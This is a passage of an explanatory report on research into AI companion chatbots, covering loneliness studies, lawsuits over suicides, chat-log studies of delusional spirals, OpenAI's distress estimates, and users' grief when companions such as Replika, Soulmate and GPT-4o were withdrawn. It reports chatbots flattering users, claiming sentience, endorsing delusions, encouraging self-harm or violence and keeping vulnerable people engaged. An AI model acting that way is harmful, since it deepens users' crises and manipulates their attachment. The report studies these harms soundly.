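If b is above zero, people tend to feel more isolated than usual after a period of heavier use. If d is above zero, they tend to use chatbots more after feeling isolated. The equations include the previous level of each outcome because a lonely spell can last for months, and without that term b might reflect loneliness that was already there.

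On the single question about isolation, Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. On the broader measure, feeling less connected also predicted heavier use, but heavier use did not reliably predict a loss of connection.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn attributes the mismatch to feelings of isolation shifting easily, while people's sense of their social connections is more stable and so harder for a chatbot to change. That is plausible, but a single question is also a cruder measure, and the analyses were exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for patterns rather than testing one prediction fixed in advance. One positive result out of two could be partly luck, and Folk and Dunn urge caution.

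Comparing people with themselves removes only the influences that stay the same over time. If someone falls ill in March, chats more that spring and is lonelier by summer, the chatbot could wrongly appear to be the cause. The researchers checked some such events, including moving house, breaking up and becoming a parent, and none was followed by heavier chatbot use. Illness, unemployment or a quarrel with a friend could still have affected the results. More than half of the participants also missed at least one survey, and those who dropped out may have changed differently from those who stayed.

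### Replika users before and after they joined a forum

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, identified Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" and collected everything those users had posted on the site in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They matched 1,984 of these users with people who had similar posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress. One comparison group discussed chatbots such as ChatGPT, another discussed voice assistants such as Alexa, and a third posted about neither.

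Software trained on posts from a forum for lonely people estimated what share of each person's posts expressed loneliness. The researchers then compared the changes:

Estimated effect = change among Replika users − change in the comparison group

By this measure, expressions of loneliness and signs of depression rose among Replika users relative to all three groups. Replika users also wrote more about other people and relationships.

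The "rise" in loneliness comes mostly from people in the comparison groups sounding less lonely. The paper's figure for the change is just 0.03 among Replika users, compared with −0.30, −0.43 and −0.47 in the comparison groups. Replika may have stopped its users from recovering as the others did, but the matching could also have produced this pattern. Some people in the comparison groups would have resembled the Replika users only because they were having an unusually bad year, and they would probably have recovered anyway.

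Another problem is that people may use Replika for months before they post about it, so the "before" year can include a good deal of use. The data also cover each person's whole posting history, which may include posts in the Replika forums, where loneliness is a common subject. A person could sound lonelier on Reddit simply because they had found somewhere to talk about loneliness.

Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* calls the work "one of the first causal, long-term examinations" of the subject, but according to the paper itself, the design can't establish true causality.

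Another widely reported result is even weaker evidence about actual users. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes a paper by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria, *The Dual Impact of AI Emotional Intelligence on Users*. In the research, 167 university students read about a chatbot and imagined using it, and 350 others did much the same, some with the help of a video. Those who imagined an emotionally intelligent chatbot gave answers that indicated better mental health and less interest in seeing people. The researchers did not track changes in users' friendships, although the headline suggests they did.

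The experiments show what students expect such a chatbot to do. The researchers also read online comments by Replika users, one of whom said they hardly had time left for friends.

### Does loneliness come first, or the chatbot?

The evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots is fairly good. Folk and Dunn found this pattern on both of their measures. In the Character.AI survey, people with fewer relatives and friends to confide in were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. The difference was modest, about three percentage points for each standard deviation in network size, compared with an average of 11.8%. Single people were slightly less likely than people in relationships to give that reason.

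Loneliness also isn't what brings most people to these apps. When Liu and colleagues asked people why they had started, companionship made up 12% of the reasons given and interest in the technology 31%.

Companionship users in the Character.AI survey may have had lower well-being simply because lonely people seek out chatbots. That doesn't so easily explain why people in Folk and Dunn's study felt more isolated after using chatbots more than usual. In the large French trial, people asked to confide in AI became lonelier, which also suggests that chatbots can add to loneliness, but *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* found no such effect with Replika. That result weakens the evidence that chatbots deepen loneliness, which points to a small average effect.

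If both are true, they could form a vicious circle. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes how this might work: people with few friends turn to a companion, see others less and become lonelier still. But two real effects don't necessarily make a strong circle. Its strength depends on multiplying them:

Extra isolation after one full turn = d × b

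Suppose, using invented numbers, that one extra point of isolation leads to 0.2 points more chatbot use, and that each point of use leads to 0.2 points more isolation. The first cycle of this feedback loop adds only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 points of isolation, and the second adds 0.0016, so the effect fades almost at once. Each cycle would add more than the last only if the two effects multiplied together exceeded 1.

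Folk and Dunn's data give some reason to think that, for most people, loneliness and social chatbot use only weakly reinforce each other. If the cycle were strong and common, average social use should have risen over the year, but according to Hedrih it did not change significantly. A few people could still have grown lonelier and used chatbots more while others lost interest, without changing the average much. Most likely, loneliness leads some people to chatbots, and heavier social use then makes some of them a little lonelier.

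### Who seems to benefit, and who to lose

Liu and colleagues used software to sort their 404 participants into seven types, based on how they used chatbots, how lonely they were and other characteristics.

| Type | Share | Loneliness | Notable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23% | Low | Outgoing, with strong social networks |
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18% | Below average | Heavy and often problematic use, but adequate social ties |
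| Lonely light users | 15% | High | Low self-esteem; often discuss personal problems |
| Lonely moderate users | 14% | High | Problematic use; few social contacts |
| AI-wary light users | 12% | Low | Distrust AI and use it for practical purposes |
| Socially challenged frequent users | 11% | High | Low trust in other people; short sessions |
| Disengaged light users | 8% | Average | Brief, infrequent chats |

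The fulfilled dependent users and the lonely moderate users both scored high on problematic use, but the fulfilled users were less lonely than average and said that chatbots had improved their dealings with other people. These results could mean that a chatbot is safe for people who have friends and risky for those who don't, but they don't establish it.

Liu and colleagues call the types exploratory, and they are more useful for describing possible users than for predicting who will come to harm. The researchers used loneliness to help define the types, so differences in loneliness between them are expected. The types also overlap heavily. A common test of such groupings, the silhouette score, runs from −1 to 1 and is high when people are much closer to their own group than to any other. The score was −0.04, so a typical participant fitted a neighbouring type about as well as their own.

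Zhang and colleagues tested subgroups more directly, by checking whether the link between chatbot use and well-being differed according to why people used chatbots. The results for people who named companionship as their main reason come from adding two of the published figures:

| Change in well-being for each standard deviation of | Other users | Companionship users |
|---|---|---|
| More intensive use | +0.30 | 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01 |
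| More willingness to share personal matters | +0.08 | 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30 |

Intensive use was associated with higher well-being among people who came for reasons other than company, but made no difference among those who came for company. Sharing personal matters was associated with clearly lower well-being only in the companionship group. Between people, by contrast, opening up tends to go with feeling better. A simple explanation is that people in trouble have more to share. Of the most personal messages, 61% concerned emotional distress.

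Only about 133 people named companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, so both findings rely on a small group. Neither finding appeared when the researchers identified companionship use from people's descriptions of their chatbots. The donated chats did not show the difference in intensity either, and they were too limited to test the difference in sharing.

Researchers worry most about people with few friends, but the published accounts of this group conflict. Stanford HAI says that intense use was associated with poor well-being among people with small social networks, especially when they wanted companionship. But in the paper's figures, the link between companionship use and well-being was about the same whatever the size of a person's network. The study had so few companionship users, though, that it could have missed a moderate difference.

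Intensive use in general, by contrast, was associated with higher well-being, especially among people with small social networks. Each additional standard deviation of intensity went with well-being 0.36 higher among people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average, and 0.14 higher among those whose networks were one standard deviation larger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefit of having friends. It is also possible that chatbots help people with few friends more, and a single survey can't show which explanation is right. People with small networks still had much lower well-being overall, and using a chatbot for companionship did not make up the difference.

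The Association for Psychological Science says the effect on severely lonely people is still unknown. The surveys described here may include few of them, because the researchers recruited mainly from panels of paid survey respondents.

How people use the chatbot may matter as much as how lonely they are. The same article describes an experiment in which Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, and the other half used AI for something unrelated. Those who prepared with AI were more likely to have the conversation.

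Some companion users rehearse conversations with a chatbot without being prompted to. Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 companion users, including a widowed man whose conversations with a friend kept trailing off. He tried out what he wanted to say on a character who resembled her and found that it helped him organize his thoughts. A younger woman in the same study no longer saw much need for friends and said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." She said she had tried to put people first but usually ended up alone in bed, chatting with Replika.

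## Suicide, delusions and other severe harm

The most severe outcomes are too rare for the trials and surveys described so far to detect. If a chatbot caused one extra death for every 100,000 users, a study of 2,000 people would almost certainly record none. The evidence comes instead from lawsuits, donated chat logs, medical records and the companies' own counts. These sources link severe harm more to long conversations, flattery and professed affection than to notifications, but none can show how often chatbots cause it.

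### Lawsuits over deaths

The best-known case against Character.AI, Garcia v. Character Technologies, concerns a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide in 2024. His mother alleged that the company made the app addictive and manipulative, and that a character her son had become attached to urged him to "come home" to it in their last exchange. That message resembles the pleas to stay or return that researchers have recorded in companion apps. The company argued that its characters' words were protected speech. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed, without deciding whether the app had caused the death.

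Character.AI settled with the families who had sued it, so no jury decided the cases. They ended in October 2026, the month the company filed for bankruptcy. A settlement is not a finding of fault, and it keeps internal documents and chat logs from being examined at a trial. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court records published by an app maker, reports that no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026.

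In Raine v. OpenAI, the main case against the company, the parents of a 16-year-old who died in 2025 allege that ChatGPT drew their son into long daily conversations by remembering what he confided and agreeing with him, and that it discouraged him from confiding in his mother. OpenAI denied causing his death and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still keep someone talking for hours.

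Many more suits have followed. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven against OpenAI, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, 2026). In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Florida and other states have also sued OpenAI.

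The public dispute in these cases has been much more about what the chatbots said and how attached people became than about notifications. However, according to Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health*, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that led to a user's mental distress, which suggests that engagement features could also matter in court cases about chatbots.

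### Nineteen people drawn into delusions

A delusion is a belief that a person holds on to despite evidence against it. Moore and colleagues analysed the chat logs of 19 people whose conversations showed delusional thinking, such as the belief that they had awakened a conscious machine or discovered faster-than-light travel. Some answered a public call for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

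The researchers read samples of the logs and chose 28 labels for what users and chatbots did. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each label fitted each message, given the three messages before it. On a test set of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority judgment of human readers 77.9% of the time. Because software can mistake a figure of speech for a threat, two researchers read every message it had marked as suicidal or violent. They kept 69 of the 81 messages marked as suicidal and 82 of the 133 marked as violent.

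| What happened in the logs | How often |
|---|---|
| User showed delusional thinking | 15.5% of users' messages |
| Chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% of chatbots' messages |
| Chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% of chatbots' messages |
| Chatbot told the user that others admired them | 3.6% of chatbots' messages |
| User expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm | 69 messages |
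| User expressed thoughts of violence | 82 messages |

The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. After suicidal messages, they discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% (about seven cases). They discouraged violence after only 16.7% of violent messages. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged violence, 17% and 33.3%.

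The clearest link with engagement is conversation length. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. When users expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to express it within its next few messages. Affection may have kept these people talking, but people who were already absorbed in the conversation may also have been more likely to talk about love.

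Moore and colleagues did not compare the 19 people they studied with heavy chatbot users who came to no harm. Contented Replika users also exchange declarations of love with a character that claims to have feelings, so these behaviours can't be treated as signs of delusion. The researchers present their labels as a description of what happened to the 19 people, not as a way to diagnose anyone else.

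### Who leads whom

A chatbot might deepen a delusion, or it might just repeat what an ill person would have gone on believing anyway. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 people, gathered in the same way, to compare these explanations. They built a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades:

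Influence left after k turns = β × 0.5^(k ÷ h)

Here β (beta) is the message's initial strength and h is its half-life, counted in turns by whoever is being influenced. Each extra unit of influence multiplies the odds of another delusional message by about 2.7. The paper's estimates give these values:

| Influence of | β | h | After 1 turn | After 2 turns | After 3 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
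| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.26 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on them. Once the chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so, which is one reason a very long conversation might be riskier than several short ones. A version of the statistical model in which chatbots had no influence on users fitted the logs much worse.

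This result shows that the chatbot's messages help predict the user's next ones, but not that they cause them. Someone in a manic episode, for example, might return to the same belief whatever the chatbot said. The software that labelled the messages was also wrong about roughly a third of the user messages it marked as delusional. An experiment that deliberately reinforced people's delusions would settle the question, but it would be unethical.

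### Larger collections of cases

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that people had sent to the Human Line Project about themselves or someone close to them. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. Four of the 185 reports described a death by suicide. Social isolation appeared in 56.8% of all reports, job loss in 16.8% and lost sleep in 15.7%.

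Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, at 20.0%, and ChatGPT was the product in 68.1% of cases. People reported intensive use in 22.7% of cases, but they mostly described events in their own words, so others may have used a chatbot for hours a day without mentioning it. In reports that gave a date, most of the harm began between April and September 2025. This timing fits the release of OpenAI's overly agreeable GPT-4o update in April. However, OpenAI soon withdrew the update, and growing use of chatbots could have produced the same pattern.

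Nobody verified the reports, and Morrin and colleagues say the reports don't show how common such harm is or what caused it. The reports are also not fully independent of the chat-log studies, because the same support group supplied cases to all three.

Medical records avoid some of this self-selection. Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients (Fortune, 2026) and found 38 for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful part (Moore and colleagues). The harms included reinforced false beliefs, encouragement of self-harm and worse eating disorders (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*). The 38 patients are about 0.07% of the total, but this is not the risk to patients who use chatbots, because many of the patients may never have used one and doctors may not have asked those who did.

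News coverage gives a more distorted picture, since deaths are far more likely to make the news than lost sleep. Chung and colleagues (2026) examined 71 articles describing 36 cases and found that they clustered around suicides of young people. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review, notes daily use lasting several hours and reported times from first use to harm ranging from less than 48 hours to months. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, written by clinicians, describes a minority of users who drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people may come first.

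In October 2026 a Futurism headline, citing new research, said that chatbots "appear to be causing serious psychological harms". The article, Dupré's *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (2026), covers *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026), which reviews earlier work and contains no new data. The paper argues that simulated empathy and excessive validation can form a feedback loop with a user's distress. That is a reasonable account of how harm might arise, but the paper says only that companionship use "has also been associated with" severe outcomes, which is a much weaker claim than the headline's.

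### More than a million people a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the shares of users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dataconomy (2025). Multiplying each share by that total gives an estimate of the number of people.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
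|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Morrin and colleagues give a more recent figure of 900 million weekly users. If the shares had stayed the same, the totals would now be 630,000, 1.35 million and 1.35 million. But OpenAI has since changed its models, and it warned that its estimates could change materially. The three groups overlap, so adding the totals would count some people twice.

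Some of the people counted are not in danger. OpenAI explains that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In an invented example, 100 of every 100,000 users are planning suicide and the software detects 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 60 of the other 99,900, it reports 150 people, or 0.15% of users, and two in five of those are false alarms. The software can also miss people who don't reveal their intentions.

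Even a perfect count would not measure how often ChatGPT causes harm. Some people were suicidal before they opened the app, and may have opened it for that reason. ChatGPT could have made them worse, helped them or made no difference, and the count would be the same. The count also leaves out people whose sleep and friendships suffered but who never said so in a chat.

OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 made replies that broke the company's guidelines 65% to 80% less common in such conversations. Clinicians comparing the new model with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies in difficult cases, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. These results measure the models' replies, not what happened to users afterwards.

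One of OpenAI's examples shows how hard it is to separate support from engagement. When a user says they prefer talking to AI, the chatbot praises real people and tells the user they deserve connection with others. It also offers to be there "anytime" and ends with a question, which invites the user to keep chatting.

### Students who said Replika kept them alive

Some people credit a chatbot with saving their life. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. Thirty of them, or 3%, said without being asked that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One said Replika was "almost certainly" the only thing that had stopped them on at least one occasion.

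These accounts deserve the same weight as reports of harm. The students volunteered them in answer to general questions, so others with similar experiences may not have mentioned them. A companion could be especially valuable to an isolated person at such a moment, and 43% of the whole sample were severely or very severely lonely. Some students said they valued having someone to talk to who would not judge them.

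But the 3% figure does not measure the share of Replika users whose lives the app saves. The researchers emailed a list of users and offered a $20 gift card for a survey lasting 40 to 60 minutes. People who had quit in the first month could not take part, and those who had come to dislike Replika were probably less likely to answer. Because anyone who had died could not answer, the survey could record suicides that people believed Replika had prevented, but not those it had failed to prevent or contributed to.

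The study by Maples and colleagues also had no group of similar students without Replika. Its comparison group was the other 976 Replika users. Many people who consider suicide never attempt it, and a student without Replika might have called a friend or waited for the crisis to pass. The 30 students' accounts of what they felt can't establish what would have happened to them without Replika.

Replika has also changed since the survey in late 2021. At the time, it included exchanges written by clinical psychologists and immediately referred users who mentioned suicide to crisis lines, so some of the benefit may have come from those features rather than from companionship. The evidence of benefit is better for chatbots built as treatment. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which one such chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting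 list, but a supervised treatment differs greatly from a commercial companion.

### What company records could show

A case report can show what a chatbot said, in what order, and whether it failed to respond safely to someone in danger. One such report is enough to justify fixing a fault. It can also point to a pattern worth studying, such as very long conversations. To estimate the harm from a feature, researchers would have to compare people exposed to it with similar people who were not.

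Companies hold much of the data this research requires, including logs of how long each person chats, which model they use, which notifications they receive and when the software detects signs of a crisis. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and to publish safety experiments whatever the result. Researchers would also need the same records for users who came to no harm, to tell whether chatting for five hours a day was unusual.

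Heavy use can be a result of illness as well as a cause, so the fairest comparison would use the tests companies already run. When a company gives a random half of its users a safer model or a limit on notifications first, researchers could compare the two halves before everyone gets the change. This would not expose anyone to a new risk.

A companion app's usage logs do not show who died or went to hospital. In the logs, a user who has died looks the same as one who has lost interest, and the app might even schedule a message asking the dead user to come back. To identify these outcomes, researchers would have to link usage data to health and death records, with users' consent or strict legal safeguards.

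Detecting an effect on suicide would also require a very large study. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 users die by suicide in a year, and a feature raises that to 12. Researchers would need to follow about 4.3 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only the largest products have that many users, so for most companion apps researchers would have to study more common outcomes, such as emergency visits or psychiatric admissions.

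## What happens when a companion changes or disappears

Researchers can look for emotional dependence by observing what people do when they suddenly lose access to a chatbot. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots caused more separation distress than cold ones, but participants knew from the start when the chats would end. Companies have also withdrawn or altered chatbots that people had chosen and expected to keep. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 such events between February 2023 and May 2026. The companies acted for reasons of safety, law or other outside rules in half of them, and for business reasons in most of the rest.

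### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app let minors see sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users worldwide. It gave them no warning. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later, the company let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

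*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. The researchers used software to classify the mood of each post and search for particular words.

| Posts in Replika forums | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93.1 | 373.9 |
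| Negative posts per day | 22.9 | 140.9 |
| Positive posts per day | 24.0 | 60.1 |
| Posts with mental-health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Negative posts rose sixfold while total posts rose fourfold, so the negative share rose from about 25% to 38%, and it stayed high for nearly a month. The researchers found no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so seasonal patterns and ordinary complaints about updates are unlikely explanations.

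The rise in mental-health terms, such as "I want to die" and "I feel alone", is more worrying, but these terms appeared in fewer than one in 150 of the later posts. About five times as many posts mentioned a refund, so some of the anger came from customers who had lost something they paid for. The researchers also read 100 posts related to serious problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly described mental-health struggles, but 32 of those blamed the changes to Replika. Forum posts can't show whether the same people's health got worse, since many posters may have come to Reddit only to complain. Still, the forum's moderators were concerned enough to post links to suicide prevention hotlines.

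### The closure of Soulmate

Some unhappy Replika users moved to a smaller app called Soulmate, and according to Futurism, some stayed after Replika restored the feature. Soulmate closed later in 2023 with about a week's notice.

For *Deletion, departure, death*, Banks (2024) asked 58 Soulmate users open-ended questions in the days before and after the app closed. Most described the loss as a death, some metaphorically and others literally. Many had worked out with their companion how to handle the end. Syracuse University's iSchool, where Banks works, reports that a few people were only disappointed while others were deeply distraught.

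Most of the 58 coped by saving a description of the companion's personality and recreating it on another app. Futurism describes a married man who built an imitation of his companion, Sam, from answers he had collected before the shutdown. A woman called Coyote asked her companion whether she should do the same. It told her not to, so she held a farewell ritual the day before the app closed.

Rebuilding a companion within days suggests a strong wish to keep it, but it doesn't show that the person couldn't have coped without one. People who weren't upset by the closure had little reason to answer questions about it, so the study can't show how many Soulmate users grieved.

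### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it replaced GPT-4o with the new model for most ChatGPT users. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models now had better personalities and let users adjust their warmth, and that it wanted to focus on the models most people used. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would be 800,000 people, though fewer people use ChatGPT on any one day. Some business customers kept access within custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and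 other ChatGPT models*.

OpenAI had also presented the change as a gain in safety. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that the company listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." Among posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed" about the withdrawal, 52% also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. Only 31 posts used such words, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

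Wu followed the protest until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts. Posting peaked around the final retirement, despite the two weeks' notice. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 28% said no other model could adequately replace it. Only about 2% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. Soulmate's users had mostly tried to move their companions, but some GPT-4o users thought theirs could exist only in that model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote in a post Lai quotes.

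Both studies cover a campaign, so the people posting wanted to change a company's mind. The posts in Lai's study came from 381 accounts and those in Wu's from 6,270, which posted about ten times each. These posts are good evidence that some people were strongly attached to a general-purpose assistant, but they provide little evidence about the many users who switched models without comment.

### Teenagers shut out of Character.AI

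In October 2025, while facing lawsuits over harm to minors, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November. It limited them to two hours a day before removing access. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, call the ban much needed, but report that several users described it as "absolute hell".

Some of those users looked for a replacement. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for alternatives, and small developers who advertised to them there. Dennis Colley, who launched a platform called HereHaven in January 2026, told the Bureau, "People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." He said his core users were aged 16 to 25. Another developer, Minh Luong, said he got his first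 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers.

Many of the sites the Bureau reviewed asked for no proof of age beyond a ticked box. Some offered characters built around incest or self-harm. Noé Campo, who runs the site Seewa AI, could read every conversation, although the site told users their chats were encrypted. Campo had also automated re-engagement messages like those larger companies send. If someone didn't reply for several days, the system emailed them about their last conversation, with lines such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

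Nobody has published how many teenagers moved to such sites and how many stopped using companions. Seewa AI had only about 400 users, and OpenCharacter, Luong's site, had about 100,000, whose ages are unknown. A ban could leave most teenagers better off while pushing a minority, probably including some of the most attached, towards products with fewer safeguards.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to auction its business, including users' chats. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. According to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, the chats included those of 2.1 million minors, and the only bidder the company had disclosed was set up a day before it was picked.

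In early December, the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* reported a winning bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The service is to keep running, and the buyer will receive adults' data but not the accounts or data of under-18s.

This arrangement spares adult users the abrupt ending that Soulmate's users went through, but it also gives their secrets to the companion's new owner. Deleting the chats would protect those secrets but erase the memory that helps make the companion familiar.

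### What the grief shows

Grief is good evidence of attachment and differs from a customer's annoyance. Before the experiments on app updates, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever. On a scale from 0 to 100, the users rated how much they would mourn at 64 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. But they expected to be no more disappointed by losing Replika than by losing their favourite app. The participants were committed users recruited through Replika's official forums.

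Grief over losing a companion is much weaker evidence that the companion was harmful. People also grieve when a good therapist retires, and that doesn't mean the therapy was bad for them. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, a paper on mental-health apps, notes that distress may be an expected response to suddenly losing a support service, and distinguishes this grief from the withdrawal seen in behavioural addictions. In *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of 14 studies of companions that changed or vanished, Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) say the available evidence does not establish emotional dependence on them as a clinical disorder.

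Someone can also miss a product that was harming them. The ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks in Kraut and Yang's trial became less lonely, though most had used it for work. To tell a harmful companion from a helpful one, researchers would need to know how people slept, worked and got on with others in the months after losing it. The studies of Replika, Soulmate and GPT-4o did not measure this.

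Do and colleagues come closest to measuring distress across many events. They analysed 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit forums around 19 of the 30 events, from 90 days before each one to 14 days after, and used forums on films, mental health and Alexa to allow for general trends. After an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. Odds are a way of writing a share:

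Odds = share ÷ (1 − share)

If, hypothetically, 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 1.1%. The plausible range for the change in the odds runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. The software may also misclassify grief as suicidal feeling, since a post about a companion that a company has "killed" could use some of the same words.

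### Ways to wind a companion down

A company that keeps a harmful companion running continues to harm its users and attracts new ones, who may also become attached. If it shuts the companion down, it will probably hurt the most dependent users most. This is a reason to shut such products down carefully, and researchers have begun to test ways to do so.

Advance warning has the best experimental support. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *No Time to Say Goodbye*, found that warning people before ending an immersive conversation with an AI reduced their sense of loss. The reduction was 1.55 standard deviations among those who felt the strongest bond with the AI, compared with 0.81 among the rest. Losing a companion of several years is much more serious than losing a chatbot met in an experiment, so warning may help less in that case.

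Practical help may also matter. Do and colleagues checked whether companies offered any, such as a way to export chats, continued access to an old model or a farewell conversation, and found it in only eight of the 30 events. When Embodied, the maker of a children's robot called Moxie, ran out of funding, it released software intended to keep the robot's basic functions working. The immediate rise in the odds of lonely posts was 49% larger after events without help, though the plausible range is very wide, from 7% to 108%. The gap also shrank by about 4% a day, which would close it in about ten days. Companies that offer help may treat their users better in other ways too, so the help itself may not explain the whole difference.

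Letting people go back to the old version also seems to soften the loss. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Expected mourning was 50.6 out of 100 among those who read that their companion had turned cold and 8.5 among those who read that nothing had changed. An option to restore the old companion lowered the first figure to 39.0. But a company that removes a feature because it is dangerous can hardly give it back to everyone. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found in posts from five Reddit forums that people who thought a change was reversible could get stuck in repeated attempts to fix their companion. Those who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure.

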